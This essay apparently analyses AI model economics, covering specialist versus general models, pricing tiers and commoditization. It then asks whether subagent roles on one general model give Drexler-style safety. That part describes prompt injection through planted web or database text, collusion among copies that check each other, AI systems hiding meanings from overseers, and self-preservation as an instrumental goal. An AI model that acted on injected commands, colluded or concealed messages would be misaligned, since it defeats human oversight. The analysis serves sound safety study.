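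Some specialist models work on data other than language. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and its GraphCast predicts the weather from recent conditions at points on a global grid. DeepMind fitted each network to the geometry of its problem and trained AlphaFold on measured protein structures and GraphCast on decades of weather records. There is little reason to train a general model to do this, since it can call such a program as a tool, as Biomni does with biological software. AlphaFold and GraphCast are probably the best examples for Drexler's narrow-model claim.

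### When a cheaper specialist pays for itself

A specialist that matches a general model's quality is worth making if the savings cover the cost of making it. By the earlier break-even formula, a specialist that costs $50,000 to make and saves $0.002 per call pays for itself after 25 million calls. The saving is the difference between two prices, so it is very sensitive to price cuts. If a call costs $0.003 with the general model and $0.001 with the specialist, cutting the general model's price by a third, to $0.002, halves the saving and doubles the break-even point to 50 million calls.

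This assumes that making the specialist is a one-time expense. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private copy of someone else's software, which is cheap to create but expensive to keep up to date. When the supplier retires the original model, the customer has to repeat the data preparation, training and testing on a new one.

Better general models can also make a specialist obsolete before anyone retires its base model. Cognition released its coding model SWE-1.7 in July 2026, and Moonshot released the general model Kimi K3 later that month. Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 58.2% on an extended version of FrontierCode, compared with 54.6% for SWE-1.7. Cognition then started over from Kimi K3 to make SWE-2. It has replaced one main coding model after 64 days and the next after 75.

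Suppose a specialist costs F to make, saves s on each call, stays in use for T months and costs u per month to maintain. The customer breaks even if the number of calls per month is at least

v = (F/T + u) / s

The table uses F = $50,000 and u = $2,000, both invented.

| Months in use | Calls per month needed, saving $0.002 | Saving $0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 million | 27 million |
| 6 | 5.2 million | 10.3 million |
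| 12 | 3.1 million | 6.2 million |
| 24 | 2.0 million | 4.1 million |

A specialist model that lasts two months needs more than four times the traffic of one that lasts a year. Tasks that hardly change, such as sorting support tickets, therefore suit specialist models better than tasks where customers always want the latest ability.

Prices may also fall gradually. If the general model starts at $0.003 per call and its price halves every year, while the specialist stays at $0.001, the saving disappears after 19 months. Over that time, a customer with v calls a month saves, before upkeep,

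v × ∫₀¹⁹ (0.003 · 2^(−t/12) − 0.001) dt ≈ v × $0.0156

A $50,000 specialist then never pays for itself with fewer than about 3.2 million calls a month. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because cheaper chips would also make the specialist less expensive to run.

Coding agents are different because each task costs dollars rather than fractions of a cent. At list prices, Composer 2.5 saves $3.82 per task compared with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, so it would recover $50,000 after about 13,000 tasks. Training a model like Composer, which has about a trillion parameters, surely costs much more than that. But even $50 million would take only 13 million tasks to recover, if Cursor's actual savings matched those at list prices. The case for small models in agents is mostly about simple, repetitive calls, but a specialist can also pay off on long, difficult tasks if it does them well enough.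 This may be why coding companies train their own models, while firms that only need to sort invoices often don't.

### The closing of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

In 2025 OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses. The software company Tessl recalls a report in which OpenAI compared its standard models to a store-bought suit and fine-tuned ones to a tailored suit. In May 2026 OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, starting with organizations that had never used it. Since July, only organizations that had recently run a fine-tuned model have been able to train another, and none will be able to after January 6, 2027.

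OpenAI will keep existing fine-tuned models running until it retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, eight days after the last training jobs. Customers with fine-tuned versions of these models won't be able to rebuild them on a newer OpenAI model through the same service. OpenAI recommends that users of both models move to GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest general model.

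We would expect the closure if small general models had become good enough to replace most fine-tuned ones, but OpenAI may have other reasons. Serving one model to everybody is more efficient than keeping thousands of variants available, and customers without fine-tuned models are easier to move to each new release.

Companies that want a specialist can still train one from an open model. Hosting such models is a large part of Fireworks' business, and Cursor and Cognition built all the specialists in the tables above on open models. SWE-2 Flash, for instance, started from Inkling-Small, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. Using an open model also removes part of the upkeep problem, because nobody can switch off a model whose parameters the customer has downloaded. The customer then has to retrain only when a newer model is better enough to justify the cost.

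## Whether general models have become commodities

Routers show that general models come in price tiers, but the models in a tier are commodities only if customers treat rival suppliers' models as close substitutes. Usage and price data can provide better evidence of this than router menus.

In a commodity market, customers switch suppliers easily, a small price cut wins a lot of business, and margins are thin. The last two signs are connected. Economists measure the response to price by the elasticity ε, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. A seller that maximizes profit sets its price p so that

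(p − c) / p = 1 / |ε|

where c is the cost of serving one more request. If a 1% price cut brings in 10% more business, the seller's margin is 10%. If it brings in only 2% more, the margin is 50%.

### Where the usage data come from

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, the marketplace for models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic up to November 2025. It draws on records of which model handled each request and how many tokens the request used, plus topic labels that Google's text classifier gave to about 0.25% of requests. Demirer and colleagues combined OpenRouter's public figures with company-level records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

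OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how readily customers switch, because its customers are not typical. Many are startups and app developers, and a company that wanted only Claude could buy it directly from Anthropic. Nagle and Yue (2025) put OpenRouter's traffic at just under 1% of the market for running language models. Azure's customers include more established firms, but in the period studied they mainly used OpenAI's models.

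The researchers also have commercial ties. Two of the five people who wrote OpenRouter's study work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. OpenRouter itself benefits if customers believe they need many models. Three of the four economists in Demirer's group work for Microsoft or Amazon, both of which sell access to models.

### Twenty shops selling the same model

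Companies that host the same open model should come closest to selling a commodity. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model on the same day, adjusted for lasting differences between hosts, and estimated a price elasticity of demand of −1.11. A host that cut its price by 10% could expect to serve about 12% more tokens, which would raise its revenue by only 1%.

That is a weak response for what is technically the same product. By the margin formula, hosts would keep about 90% of the price as margin, which is hard to believe when more than 20 of them sell some of these models. The estimate relies on day-to-day price changes, so it misses customers who take months to move. Hosts may also raise prices when demand is strong, which would make customers look less price-sensitive than they are. The estimate could also overstate customers' sensitivity, because OpenRouter's own software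 often picks the host, partly on price.

Speed explains some of the weak response. Some hosts produce text more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model, and faster hosts tend to charge more. A customer who needs quick answers won't treat the hosts as interchangeable.

Weighted by use, the prices of open models changed in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for closed models, which customers can use only on terms set by the developer. Closed models usually keep their launch price until a successor replaces them, so nobody has a good estimate of the most important elasticity, the one between rival closed models such as Claude and GPT. To measure it, economists would need a supplier to change a model's price without changing the model.

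### Open models at a tenth of the price

Comparing open and closed models gives a rougher test of price sensitivity. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Closed models still handled most of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, though they would have lost nearly all their business if customers regarded the two as the same product. Open models' share rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue found that closed models averaged 80% of tokens while costing six times as much.

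Customers may distrust open models because of privacy, weaker support or an unfamiliar brand. The benchmarks may also miss something that customers pay for. *Switchcraft*, a May 2026 Microsoft study by Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, supports the second explanation. It tested eight models on calling software tools, for example to look up a share price and then place an order. OpenAI's six models got between 77% and 82% of the calls right. The two open models, Qwen-3.5-9B and Kimi K2.5, got 72% and 61%. They often broke the required format, made up a value or answered in prose instead of calling the tool.

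Failures like these can easily cancel out a discount. Kimi saved about 0.13 cents per query compared with GPT-5.4-mini, but its failure rate was 19 percentage points higher. If each failure took ten cents of someone's time to fix, the extra failures would cost about 1.9 cents per query, 15 times the saving.

### Whose customers a new model takes

Leading models lose their position quickly. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) notes that a model offers one of the best combinations of quality and price for only a few months. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February. For models to be replaced this quickly, customers must be able to switch fairly easily. But they may be switching to better models rather than cheaper ones, so it helps to know which models they leave.

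When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost hardly any traffic. If customers had seen the suppliers as interchangeable, a better Claude should also have drawn customers from OpenAI and Google. Two other successful launches, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, took little use from existing models and seem to have added new use. Demirer and colleagues looked at only about 20 days before and after each launch, so they would have missed slower switching.

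MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes economists' surprise that older models keep many of their users, even though OpenRouter makes swapping models easy. Changing the model's name in a request takes seconds, but a careful company then has to check that its instructions, tools and tests still work, which can take much longer.

The Azure records also suggest that companies rarely mix models. In mid-2025 slightly more than half of the firms used a single model in a given month, down from over three quarters two years earlier. Most of the others sent more than 90% of their traffic to one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms trying out alternatives rather than assigning models to tasks. Perplexity, by contrast, reports that most of its business users choose several models in a workday. Its customers differ from Azure's, and the Azure data would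 count a firm that used GPT on Azure and bought Claude elsewhere as using one model.

Some users stay with a model even when cheaper ones of similar quality appear. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it five months later, a far higher share than among later starters. The price of a given level of performance falls by about two thirds in five months at the rate Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought*.

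Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "glass slipper" effect: customers stay with the first model that solves their problem because they build software and habits around it. That is plausible, but people who try a model in its first weeks are probably heavy users who would stay active anyway. The researchers also picked out these groups after seeing the results, and even in these groups 60% of users had left.

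### Why each task has a favorite supplier

Customers use different suppliers for different work. The table shows what customers used each supplier's models for on OpenRouter in 2025, with each use as a share of that supplier's tokens.

| Supplier | Main uses |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, over 80% |
| OpenAI | Programming and technology, 29% each by late 2025 |
| Google | Mixed, including programming (18%), science (10%) and law or policy (5%) |
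| DeepSeek | Roleplay and casual chat, often over two thirds |
| Qwen | Programming, 40% to 60% |

For most of the period, Anthropic also received more than 60% of spending on programming, excluding xAI, which gave its models away for part of that time. Share of spending overstates how much an expensive model is used. If Claude cost three times as much per token as the alternatives, 60% of the spending would buy only a third of the tokens.

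Demirer and colleagues measured how concentrated each task was with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation scored close to 8,000, so its leader must have had between 80% and 90% of the tokens. OpenRouter as a whole was much less concentrated, so different tasks must have different leaders. If customers chose among interchangeable models at random, each task would look roughly like the whole platform. Demirer and colleagues conclude that models differ horizontally as well as vertically, and repeat this in a 2026 journal version.

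I think they are right that customers don't see the models as interchangeable, but this doesn't show that the models have trained specialties. Customers might favor one model for a task for several other reasons.

Content restrictions are one reason customers may choose one model over another. More than half of the tokens that open models handled were for roleplay, which Aubakirova and colleagues attribute partly to looser content filters. A customer who wants a violent fantasy story may pick an open model because a closed one refuses to write it. As with the security and biology variants, these models differ in what they are allowed to do but may not differ in skill.

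The apps people use also affect which models get traffic. Grok Code Fast 1 won a large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week, partly because the coding app Roo Code offered it for free. An app with a default model will send it most of its traffic, whatever its users would have chosen.

The mix of customers can also change much faster than the models. Science made up more than half of OpenAI's tokens early in 2025 and less than 15% by the end of the year, though OpenAI's models surely didn't get worse at science in that time. The "science" label is also misleading, since about 80% of those tokens were about machine learning and AI.

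In a small category, one customer might be enough to create a leader. Fradkin lists a chat app, Chub AI, that used 17 billion tokens in one week of April 2025. That was about 1% of OpenRouter's traffic at the time, but an app of that size could dominate a category like translation.

Some of the division by task is a division by price tier. Models used for programming averaged 0.51 on the capability index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, while those used for translation averaged 0.32. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The legal figure is surprising because many router operators send legal questions to their strongest model. Perhaps much of the legal traffic is sorting or extracting text from large collections of documents.

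The equal-price test would separate these explanations, but it can't be applied to usage data in which prices, default settings and content filters vary with the model. The leading programming model changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 almost as soon as each came out, which is the best sign that quality matters. But this shows only that programmers preferred the newest Claude, which was better at many things besides code.

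### The price ladder

These are the current list prices at OpenAI and at the top of Anthropic's range, per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The most expensive models cost 80 times as much per token as the cheapest. The price tiers stay the same from one release to the next, but the models in each tier improve. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, a middle-tier model, matched Astra's overall score in mid-November at about 15% of the cost per task.

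Roodman measured this fall in price over three years by tracking the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of scoring 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond, which cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, which *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts at a 725-fold drop. This example is far from typical, since the price would have fallen only about 47-fold at the average rate.

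A steep fall in price doesn't prove that models are commodities. OpenAI made both o3 and Luna, and even a company without rivals would cut its prices if its costs were falling this fast. Margins would be better evidence, but the large suppliers don't publish the cost of serving each model. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers per token without volume discounts, and infers that they are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. If so, even thin margins could result from the pursuit of growth rather than from interchangeable products. Prices also can't stay near the cost of serving a request for long unless something else pays for training.

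OpenRouter's customers paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025, while the median capability score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44. They apparently spent most of the savings from falling prices on better models, whereas buyers in a commodity market would normally pay less. But they didn't all want the best models. In December, about 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or lower, when the top score was above 0.7.

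The falling price also protects the large suppliers from open models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open model for cybersecurity scores about the same as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. At Roodman's rate, the price of a fixed level of performance falls about fourfold in that time, so an open model that catches up with an older closed model has to compete with a newer one that does the same work for about a quarter of the price. Tabarrok similarly argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear.

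### When the cheaper model costs more

List prices are a poor guide to what customers pay, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Agarwal and colleagues measured this by sending the same 12,282 tool-calling queries to all eight models. The last column shows the cost divided by the share of correct answers.

| Model | List price, in / out | Correct | Cost of 1,000 queries | Cost of 1,000 correct answers |
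|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15.00 | 81.3% | $6.42 | $7.90 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | $1.75 / $14.00 | 82.3% | $4.31 | $5.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.75 / $4.50 | 80.3% | $2.11 | $2.63 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 / $3.00 | 60.9% | $0.82 | $1.35 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | 77.3% | $0.86 | $1.11 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | $0.20 / $1.25 | 78.0% | $0.54 | $0.69 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | $0.05 / $0.15 | 72.4% | $0.21 | $0.29 |
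| GPT-5-nano | $0.05 / $0.40 | 79.2% | $0.19 | $0.24 |

Qwen has the same input price as GPT-5-nano and less than half the output price, but it cost 11% more per query and about 20% more per correct answer. It wrote an average of 228 tokens per answer, the most of any model, while GPT-5.3-chat wrote 47. GPT-5.4's input price is 43% higher than GPT-5.3-chat's and its output price is 7% higher, yet it cost 49% more to use and its answers were slightly worse.

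Agarwal and colleagues compared models by a ratio they call chattiness, which is a model's actual cost divided by what it would have cost if it had used the average number of tokens. It ranged from 0.78 for GPT-5.3-chat to 1.31 for Kimi. However, some of the published averages are hard to reconcile. They imply about 420 input tokens per query for Kimi and about 2,100 for GPT-5.3-chat, even though both received the same queries. Small differences, such as the one between Qwen and GPT-5-nano, may therefore be unreliable.

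The researchers' own router, Switchcraft, estimates which models will answer correctly and picks the one among them with the lowest measured cost. A router that went by list price would have favored wordy models. Switchcraft got 82.9% of the calls right, about the same as GPT-5.3-chat, at 84% lower cost. But GPT-5-nano alone got 79.2% right at less than a third of the router's cost, so a customer who could tolerate a few more errors wouldn't need the router.

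Top models with the same token prices can cost customers different amounts for the same work. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had identical token prices, but *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), from the small French review site Le Recul, found that the same task cost twice as much with one as with the other. In a commodity market, the cost of a finished task should converge, since customers are buying the finished task.

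### Which tiers look like commodities

The top tier superficially looks the most like a commodity market. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's capability index (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Their predecessors each scored 65% on tasks from Epoch's own work (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Anthropic cut its price with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI came down to the same level later in November (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

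The models' average scores are tied, but their strengths differ. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 in the first field and behind it in the second. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark of valuable professional work but call it bad at software engineering. They describe Fable 5.2 as "smart but expensive", although its token prices are the same as Astra's. Given this evidence and the loyalty of Claude's users, the market looks more like one with a few sellers who watch each other's prices than like a commodity market.

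Competition for the top tier comes largely from the tier below. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and Kan and colleagues say its price is already unjustified for many tasks. Anthropic can charge more for the hardest work because few other models can do it. But GPT-6.2 Sol matched the previous Astra within three months, so that advantage doesn't last long for any particular task, and suppliers need new models to keep it.

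The middle tier is harder to classify, but I would call it partly commoditized, mainly for work that is easy to check. Sol competes with last season's top models and with cheaper open models such as GLM-5.2, so customers have several good options. However, the tool-calling results suggest that the open models may be less reliable than their benchmark scores imply.

The cheapest models are the most like commodities. Aubakirova and colleagues found no group of loyal users for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and new small open models kept displacing older ones. OpenAI's three cheapest models in the Switchcraft test scored within two percentage points of each other. For sorting tickets or filling in forms, a router could probably swap one such model for another without anybody noticing. In LiteLLM's records, 95% of requests never reached the most expensive tier, which suggests that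 much router traffic is this undemanding.

Even cheap models don't yet have a common price. According to Artificial Analysis, Meta's new Muse Ember matches the overall score of Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task. If cheap models are commodities, Haiku should now lose most of its routine work to Muse Ember unless Anthropic cuts Haiku's price. If Haiku keeps that work at the current price, its customers must be paying for something the benchmark doesn't measure, or they find switching not worth the trouble.

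## Whether one general model in many roles is a set of services

A company with a single AI supplier can still have a planner, a researcher and a reviewer by giving one general model three sets of instructions. Supporters of the AI services view can therefore reply that specialization has moved out of the model and into the prompts, tools, permissions and software around it. Drexler makes this reply in an essay on "open agencies", where AI systems in separate roles propose, criticize and carry out plans. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence" and that large general models could fill every role. He adds in *Role Architectures Applying LLMs to Consequential Tasks* that similar roles may need only different prompts.

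The reply keeps the services claim by giving up the narrow-model claim. But Drexler also recommended services because he thought they were safer than a single powerful agent, and some of his reasons may depend on the services being different systems.

### Roles in a coding agent

Coding agents now commonly divide their work among subagents, as Willison (2026) observed in March. A subagent is a separate run of a model that the main agent starts for a side task. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes three main roles in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

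| Role | What it sees at the start | What it can do | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Its task, without the project's standing instructions or a snapshot of recent changes | Search and read files | The main agent's, except that Opus usually replaces Fable |
| Plan | The same as Explore | Search and read files | The main agent's |
| General-purpose | Its task, the standing instructions and the snapshot | Nearly everything the main agent can | The main agent's by default |

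Each subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary, which keeps search results and logs out of the main conversation. Two minor helpers run on cheaper models, with Haiku answering questions about Claude Code and Sonnet setting up the status line. All of these are general models, and any difference between them is in price tier, so the roles get their specialization from instructions and tools.

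Users can define further roles in a short text file. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents* includes a Codex example that splits a code review among three roles. An explorer runs on GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at medium effort, a reviewer on GPT-5.4 at high effort, and a documentation researcher on GPT-5.4-mini at medium effort. None of them may change files. The explorer uses a coding model, but all three roles involve code, and Willison recommends Spark for its speed.

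Some subagents hardly have a role. Claude Code can "fork" a conversation, which starts a copy of the agent with the same model, instructions and tools to work in parallel.

### Four ways to narrow a service

Instructions are the cheapest way to narrow a service, but they direct the model's abilities without removing them. A general model told to review code can still write an exploit or plan a holiday. Anyone who can put text where the model will read it can try to give it a different job. Tomašev and colleagues describe how an attacker might plant commands on a web page or in a shared database, so that an agent retrieves them and follows them as if they came from its user.

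Drexler's favorite example in 2019, machine translation, was narrow in a stronger sense. He used it to show that a system can have very broad knowledge and still do only one safe thing. Google's system translated sentences from one language to another. Given "stop translating and delete the files", it would output the same command in French. A general model instructed to translate will usually do the same, but it is able to obey the command instead. The old system was narrow because of its training, and a prompt can't make a general model narrow in the same way.

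Limits on tools and data restrict how a model can act on what it knows. A reviewer without an email tool can't send email, however well it writes. But the limits have to be tight. Anthropic says that one of its sample roles, which may read and search files and run shell commands, can't write files. Shell commands can write files, so this is true only if a sandbox or another permission rule blocks them from doing so. In Codex, permissions the user chooses during a session carry over to subagents, even if a role's own file sets different defaults. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the surrounding market enforce each role by linking it to the functions an agent may call and the database tables it may query.

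Fine-tuning falls in between, because it rewards the model for doing the new task but not for forgetting the old ones. Some unused abilities may fade, while others may return with the right prompt. A developer who relies on fine-tuning to remove a dangerous ability therefore has to test whether determined users can bring it back.

A small model that never had the ability is the surest of the four, because no prompt can make a model find a software flaw that it isn't able to find. But a small general model is also weaker at nearly everything else, including its assigned work, and it may be able to hand tasks to a stronger model. In Claude Code, a reviewer that runs on Haiku can start subagents. They run on Haiku by default, but a subagent whose role definition names Opus will run on Opus. In that case, limiting the model's ability works only if its tools are limited too.

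### Bounded tasks and visible work

Many AI safety researchers worry that a capable agent will try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both are useful for almost any long-term goal. Drexler replies that this reasoning applies only to goals about the future. A system whose only goal is to translate one sentence gains nothing from acquiring more computers. He concludes that even extremely intelligent systems could work on tasks with limits on scope, time and budget.

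Such limits apply to the task, so they work just as well when every role uses the same model. Anthropic lets users cap the number of steps a subagent takes. By default, Codex runs at most six agents at once, stops subagents from starting their own subagents, and gives each worker in a batch of similar jobs 30 minutes.

Part of Drexler's argument applies less well to a general model. He expected training for a task to suppress planning that didn't serve the task, since such planning wastes resources. That is plausible for a system developers have optimized for one job. But a general model in a reviewer's role learned from a huge range of other work, some of it long and open-ended, and nobody has trained those habits away for this role. A time limit on a task also doesn't limit the task's consequences because, as Drexler notes, proposing a long-term plan can be a short task. Both limits weaken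 if a role keeps notes between jobs, as Claude Code optionally allows.

The division of labor remains partly visible. When one role hands work to another, there is a written request and a written result that a person can check, whereas a single agent might do everything in one long run. But the main agent in Claude Code sees only the subagent's summary, so it won't notice if the summary leaves out a failed test. Someone would have to read the subagent's full record to find the omission. One reader of Drexler's essay also expected AI systems that talk to each other to start hiding meanings in ordinary language, and to do this more as they were trained further.

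In terms of Ngo's dilemma, using one strong model for every role avoids the difficulty of combining weak services, but making that model safe is still difficult.

### Copies that check each other

A second AI system could check a very capable system's answers for deception, but the two might collude. In section 20 of his report, Drexler argues that collusion is fragile and that developers can easily prevent it. He lists five conditions that disrupt it. Roles on a shared model meet these conditions to different degrees.

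| Condition that disrupts collusion | Roles that share one model |
|---|---|
| Many participants | Easy to arrange, since copies are cheap, but the copies may all decide alike |
| A single defector can spoil the plan | Possible, though a reason that persuades one copy to collude may persuade them all |
| Participants with different histories and objectives | Largely missing, since only the instructions and context differ |
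| One-off decisions that others can't observe | Available if each role starts without memory |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Partly available, but copies can guess how other copies will reason |

Drexler considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems infer that others like themselves exist and cooperate with them without communicating. He answers that they would also infer that systems unlike themselves exist, such as adversarial judges, and would see that deception is risky. This answer fails if every judge is a copy of the system it judges. Drexler has since suggested that developers can make copies of a model more diverse through prompting and fine-tuning, but prompting may add little diversity.

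Checks can also fail without collusion, if the checker makes the same mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this to software security, where one person traditionally writes a program, another defends it and a third attacks it to find weaknesses. If the same kind of model does all three jobs, the defender and the attacker may overlook the same attacks as the builder.

Barnett's worry about inherited faults therefore applies to the checkers too. It is compatible with the advantage Tomašev and colleagues see in using copies. Copies with the same goals will work together smoothly, which is good if those goals match their users' and bad if they don't. Tomašev and colleagues also propose several layers of protection, which they say would be robust if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated. That condition would be hard to meet if copies of one model ran all the layers.

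### How often different models make the same mistake

A company could use different models for different roles. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models guessed at random |
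|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is too low a baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of all mistakes and the other two attract 15% each. Two completely unrelated models that both err will then agree

0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535

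or 53.5% of the time, which is close to the Helm figure. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, makes the general point that the amount of excess agreement researchers find depends on what they count as independence, and on which models and questions they include.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a stricter baseline. They had 38 models answer each question in ten benchmarks five times. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They then measured how much more often the pair gave the same wrong answer than this estimate predicted, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The average excess was roughly 0.14. Models therefore share more mistakes than tempting answers alone explain, but the excess is smaller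 than their raw agreement suggests.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs share the most mistakes. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the texts with a compression program. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is two texts joined together, the distance between the texts is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

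Texts that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is small. To exclude similarity that comes only from using the same characters, the researchers adjusted for the distance between scrambled versions of the texts. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared mistakes was weak, at −0.216, but negative on all ten benchmarks. Similarity of meaning alone predicted almost none of the shared mistakes, so two models can give answers that differ in wording, or even in meaning, and still be wrong together.

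*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. With a correlation of 0.78 and equally large errors, averaging the three forecasts would cut the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. But the high correlations partly reflect how unpredictable the events were. Even two forecasters who knew the true odds of every event would make errors, and because their forecasts would be identical, those errors would have a correlation of 1.

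### Changing the prompt or changing the model

The most direct evidence on roles comes from programming. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 problems in five programming languages. They used three prompts: a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for an unconventional solution. They then combined programs by majority vote and measured

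effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain if failures were independent

For votes among five programs, the results depended mostly on the choice of model.

| What the five programs had in common | Effectiveness if the same | If mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

In a simplified example, five programs are each right 80% of the time. If they failed independently, the majority would be right 94% of the time. With an effectiveness of 0.24, it would be right about 83% of the time, and with 0.44, about 86%. Mixing models nearly doubles the benefit of voting, but still gives less than half the benefit that independent failures would.

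Mixing prompts added almost nothing, which counts against the idea that prompts alone can make copies diverse. But the experiment doesn't quite test that idea, because all three prompts asked for the same program in a different style, and the sets with the same prompt could still contain different models. Nogueira and colleagues didn't try a bigger change, such as telling one copy to write a program and another to break it.

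A more diverse set of programs also isn't necessarily more reliable. Votes among five programs from one model were right 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed sets, probably because the best models supplied more of the single-model sets. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers put the reliability of a single program at 88%, even though by their own count only about 68% of the programs they kept passed every test. A company that wants the best result today may reasonably choose five copies of the strongest model, but it would have less protection against mistakes that model makes consistently.

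### One supplier's price ladder or several suppliers

Kim and colleagues tested which characteristics of two models predict that they will make the same mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by another 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, since two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed roughly 13.5 points more often. Models of similar size also shared more mistakes.

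Models sold under different suppliers' names can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Buying both would have given a customer almost no diversity.

These figures give a rough idea of what a company loses by choosing all its models from one price ladder. Suppose a strong model checks a weaker one by answering the same question and comparing answers, so it accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Suppose also that the strong model errs on half of the questions the weaker one misses. At the Hugging Face rates, it accepts about 20% of the wrong answers if the two models are unrelated and about 27% if they share a developer and an architecture. At the Helm rates, it accepts 30% or 31%, so sharing a developer makes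 hardly any difference.

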